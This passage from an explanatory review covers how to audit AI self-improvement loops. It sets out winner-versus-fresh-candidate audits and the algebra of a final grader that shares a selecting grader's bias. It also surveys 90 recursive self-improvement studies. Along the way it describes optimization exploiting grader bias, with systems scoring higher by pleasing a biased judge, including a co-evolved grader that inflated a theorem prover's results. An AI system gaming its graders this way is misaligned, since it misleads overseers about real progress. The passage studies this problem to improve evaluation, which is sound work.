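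Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score, and another 1 in 1,000 is excellent. About 0.9% of pools of 100 contain both kinds, and in those pools the grader wrongly picks a bad one. A random pair contains one of each only once in 500,000 draws. But the bad kind wins almost 10% of pools, because the grader picks it whenever it appears, so comparing a winner with a fresh candidate reveals the error about once in 10,500 tries.

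Ma and Zhao also prove that no other kind of audit can give this guarantee with far fewer experiments, but a weaker guarantee does need far fewer. To show that the grader seriously overrates the winner in at most 1% of pools, a developer needs to test only about 300 winners, whatever the pool size. With pools of 100, getting the same guarantee by testing random candidates could take about 30,000 experiments.

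Tests of these ideas used three problems for which the true value of every candidate was known, including a set of 15,625 neural network designs. On one problem, two prediction models of the same type overrated almost the same share of random candidates, 24.7% and 25.2%. When each was used to choose from pools of 1,000, the first model's choice was never seriously overrated and the second's always was. Across 432 prediction models, the error rate from comparing winners with fresh candidates had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the value lost through bad choices, compared with 0.56 to 0.86 for the error rate on random pairs. With only 120 comparisons per model, the correlation for winners fell to between 0.80 and 0.94. A high correlation was expected, because comparing winners with fresh candidates comes close to directly simulating the selection being predicted.

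The winner audit is also conservative, because even a perfect grader sometimes picks a winner that a fresh candidate beats if the better candidate wasn't in the pool. The guarantee applies to one grader and one source of candidates. A loop that builds each candidate from earlier winners keeps changing the source, so a guarantee from early rounds may not hold later.

### When the final grader shares the bias

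So far, the fresh audit has differed from true performance only by noise, but its grader may also be biased. Chen and colleagues analyze a final grader that shares some of the selecting grader's bias. Let b(c) be the amount by which the selecting grader systematically overrates system c, and let λ be the fraction of that bias that the final grader shares. Then

final audit score(c) = true performance(c) + λ b(c) + noise(c)

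Subtracting the starting system's score from the final system's, and averaging out the noise, gives

audited gain = true gain + λ [b(final) − b(start)]

Selection favors changes that increase the bias, and the fraction λ of that increase appears as false progress.

Suppose the selecting grader overrates confident answers. It scores the starting system 1 point too high and the final system 9 points too high, while true performance rises by 2 points. The selecting audit therefore shows a gain of 10 points. A final grader with half of this bias would show a gain of 6 points, 4 of them false, and one with none of it would show the true gain of 2 points.

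Comparing the two graders' results doesn't determine the true gain. Measured gains of 10 and 6 points fit a true gain of 6 if λ is 0, a gain of 2 if λ is 0.5, and a loss of 10 if λ is 0.8. To estimate λ, the developer needs a third measurement whose errors are unrelated to the bias. It could come from a program that checks the claimed property, a set of correct answers, or a panel of experts who demonstrably agree. The check should include answers produced after optimization, because a grader that was accurate on early candidates may be inaccurate on later ones.

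Using a judge from another company is not enough to make λ zero. In the self-training study mentioned earlier, even a strict panel of three judges accepted many of the model's errors. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the graders evolve together with the systems they grade. Its evolved theorem prover beat a human-designed one only when its own grader was on the panel. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, 4.03 and 4.08.

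Such overlap is hard to avoid when a task has no checkable answer. Chen and colleagues found 25 studies of self-improvement that included open-ended tasks. For the final evaluation, one study used only human raters, four used only a model judge, and fifteen combined several kinds of grader. The other five reported no separate evaluation.

### Evidence about one system and evidence about the process

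A final audit measures the system from one run, and another run of the same loop may do much better or worse. In Hu and Tang's eight runs of the smaller model on TREC with 16 audit items, the true gains had a standard deviation of about 8 points, so a developer who measured one of those systems perfectly would still know little about how the next run would turn out. To claim that a loop reliably produces gains, a developer has to run it several times and audit each result.

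Some studies of recursive self-improvement claim that a loop has become better at finding improvements, which is even harder to show. A later version of the loop works on a later version of the system, which may be easier or harder to improve. The fairest test starts both versions of the loop from the same system with the same budget and audits what they produce. In one such test, described by Chen and colleagues, the original version of a system called MetaRSI added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2.

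Chen and colleagues counted how often researchers report evidence of these kinds. They searched for preprints that mention recursive self-improvement, up to October 2026, and found 90 studies that apply the term to their own systems. An AI assistant did most of the classification. A human independently classified a random sample that included 22 of these studies, and a third reader settled the disagreements:

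| Evidence reported | All 90 studies | Human-coded sample of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks unused for selection | 60% | 45% |
| Audits of two or more complete runs | 22% | 14% |

The third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements, so the lower figures may be more accurate, although the sample is small. Under a looser definition, 90% of the studies tested their systems on something beyond the development tasks. That figure includes 14 studies that also used the test tasks for selection, 5 that held out only part of the main result and 8 that didn't explain how they had separated the two. Only 10 of the 90 reported both the selecting score and a separate audit score for the same rounds, and readers need both to see how the gap between them develops.

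Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement process, 23 reported a relevant comparison, but only four reported starting an earlier and a later version of the process from the same system with matched budgets. Some researchers may have run checks that they did not publish.
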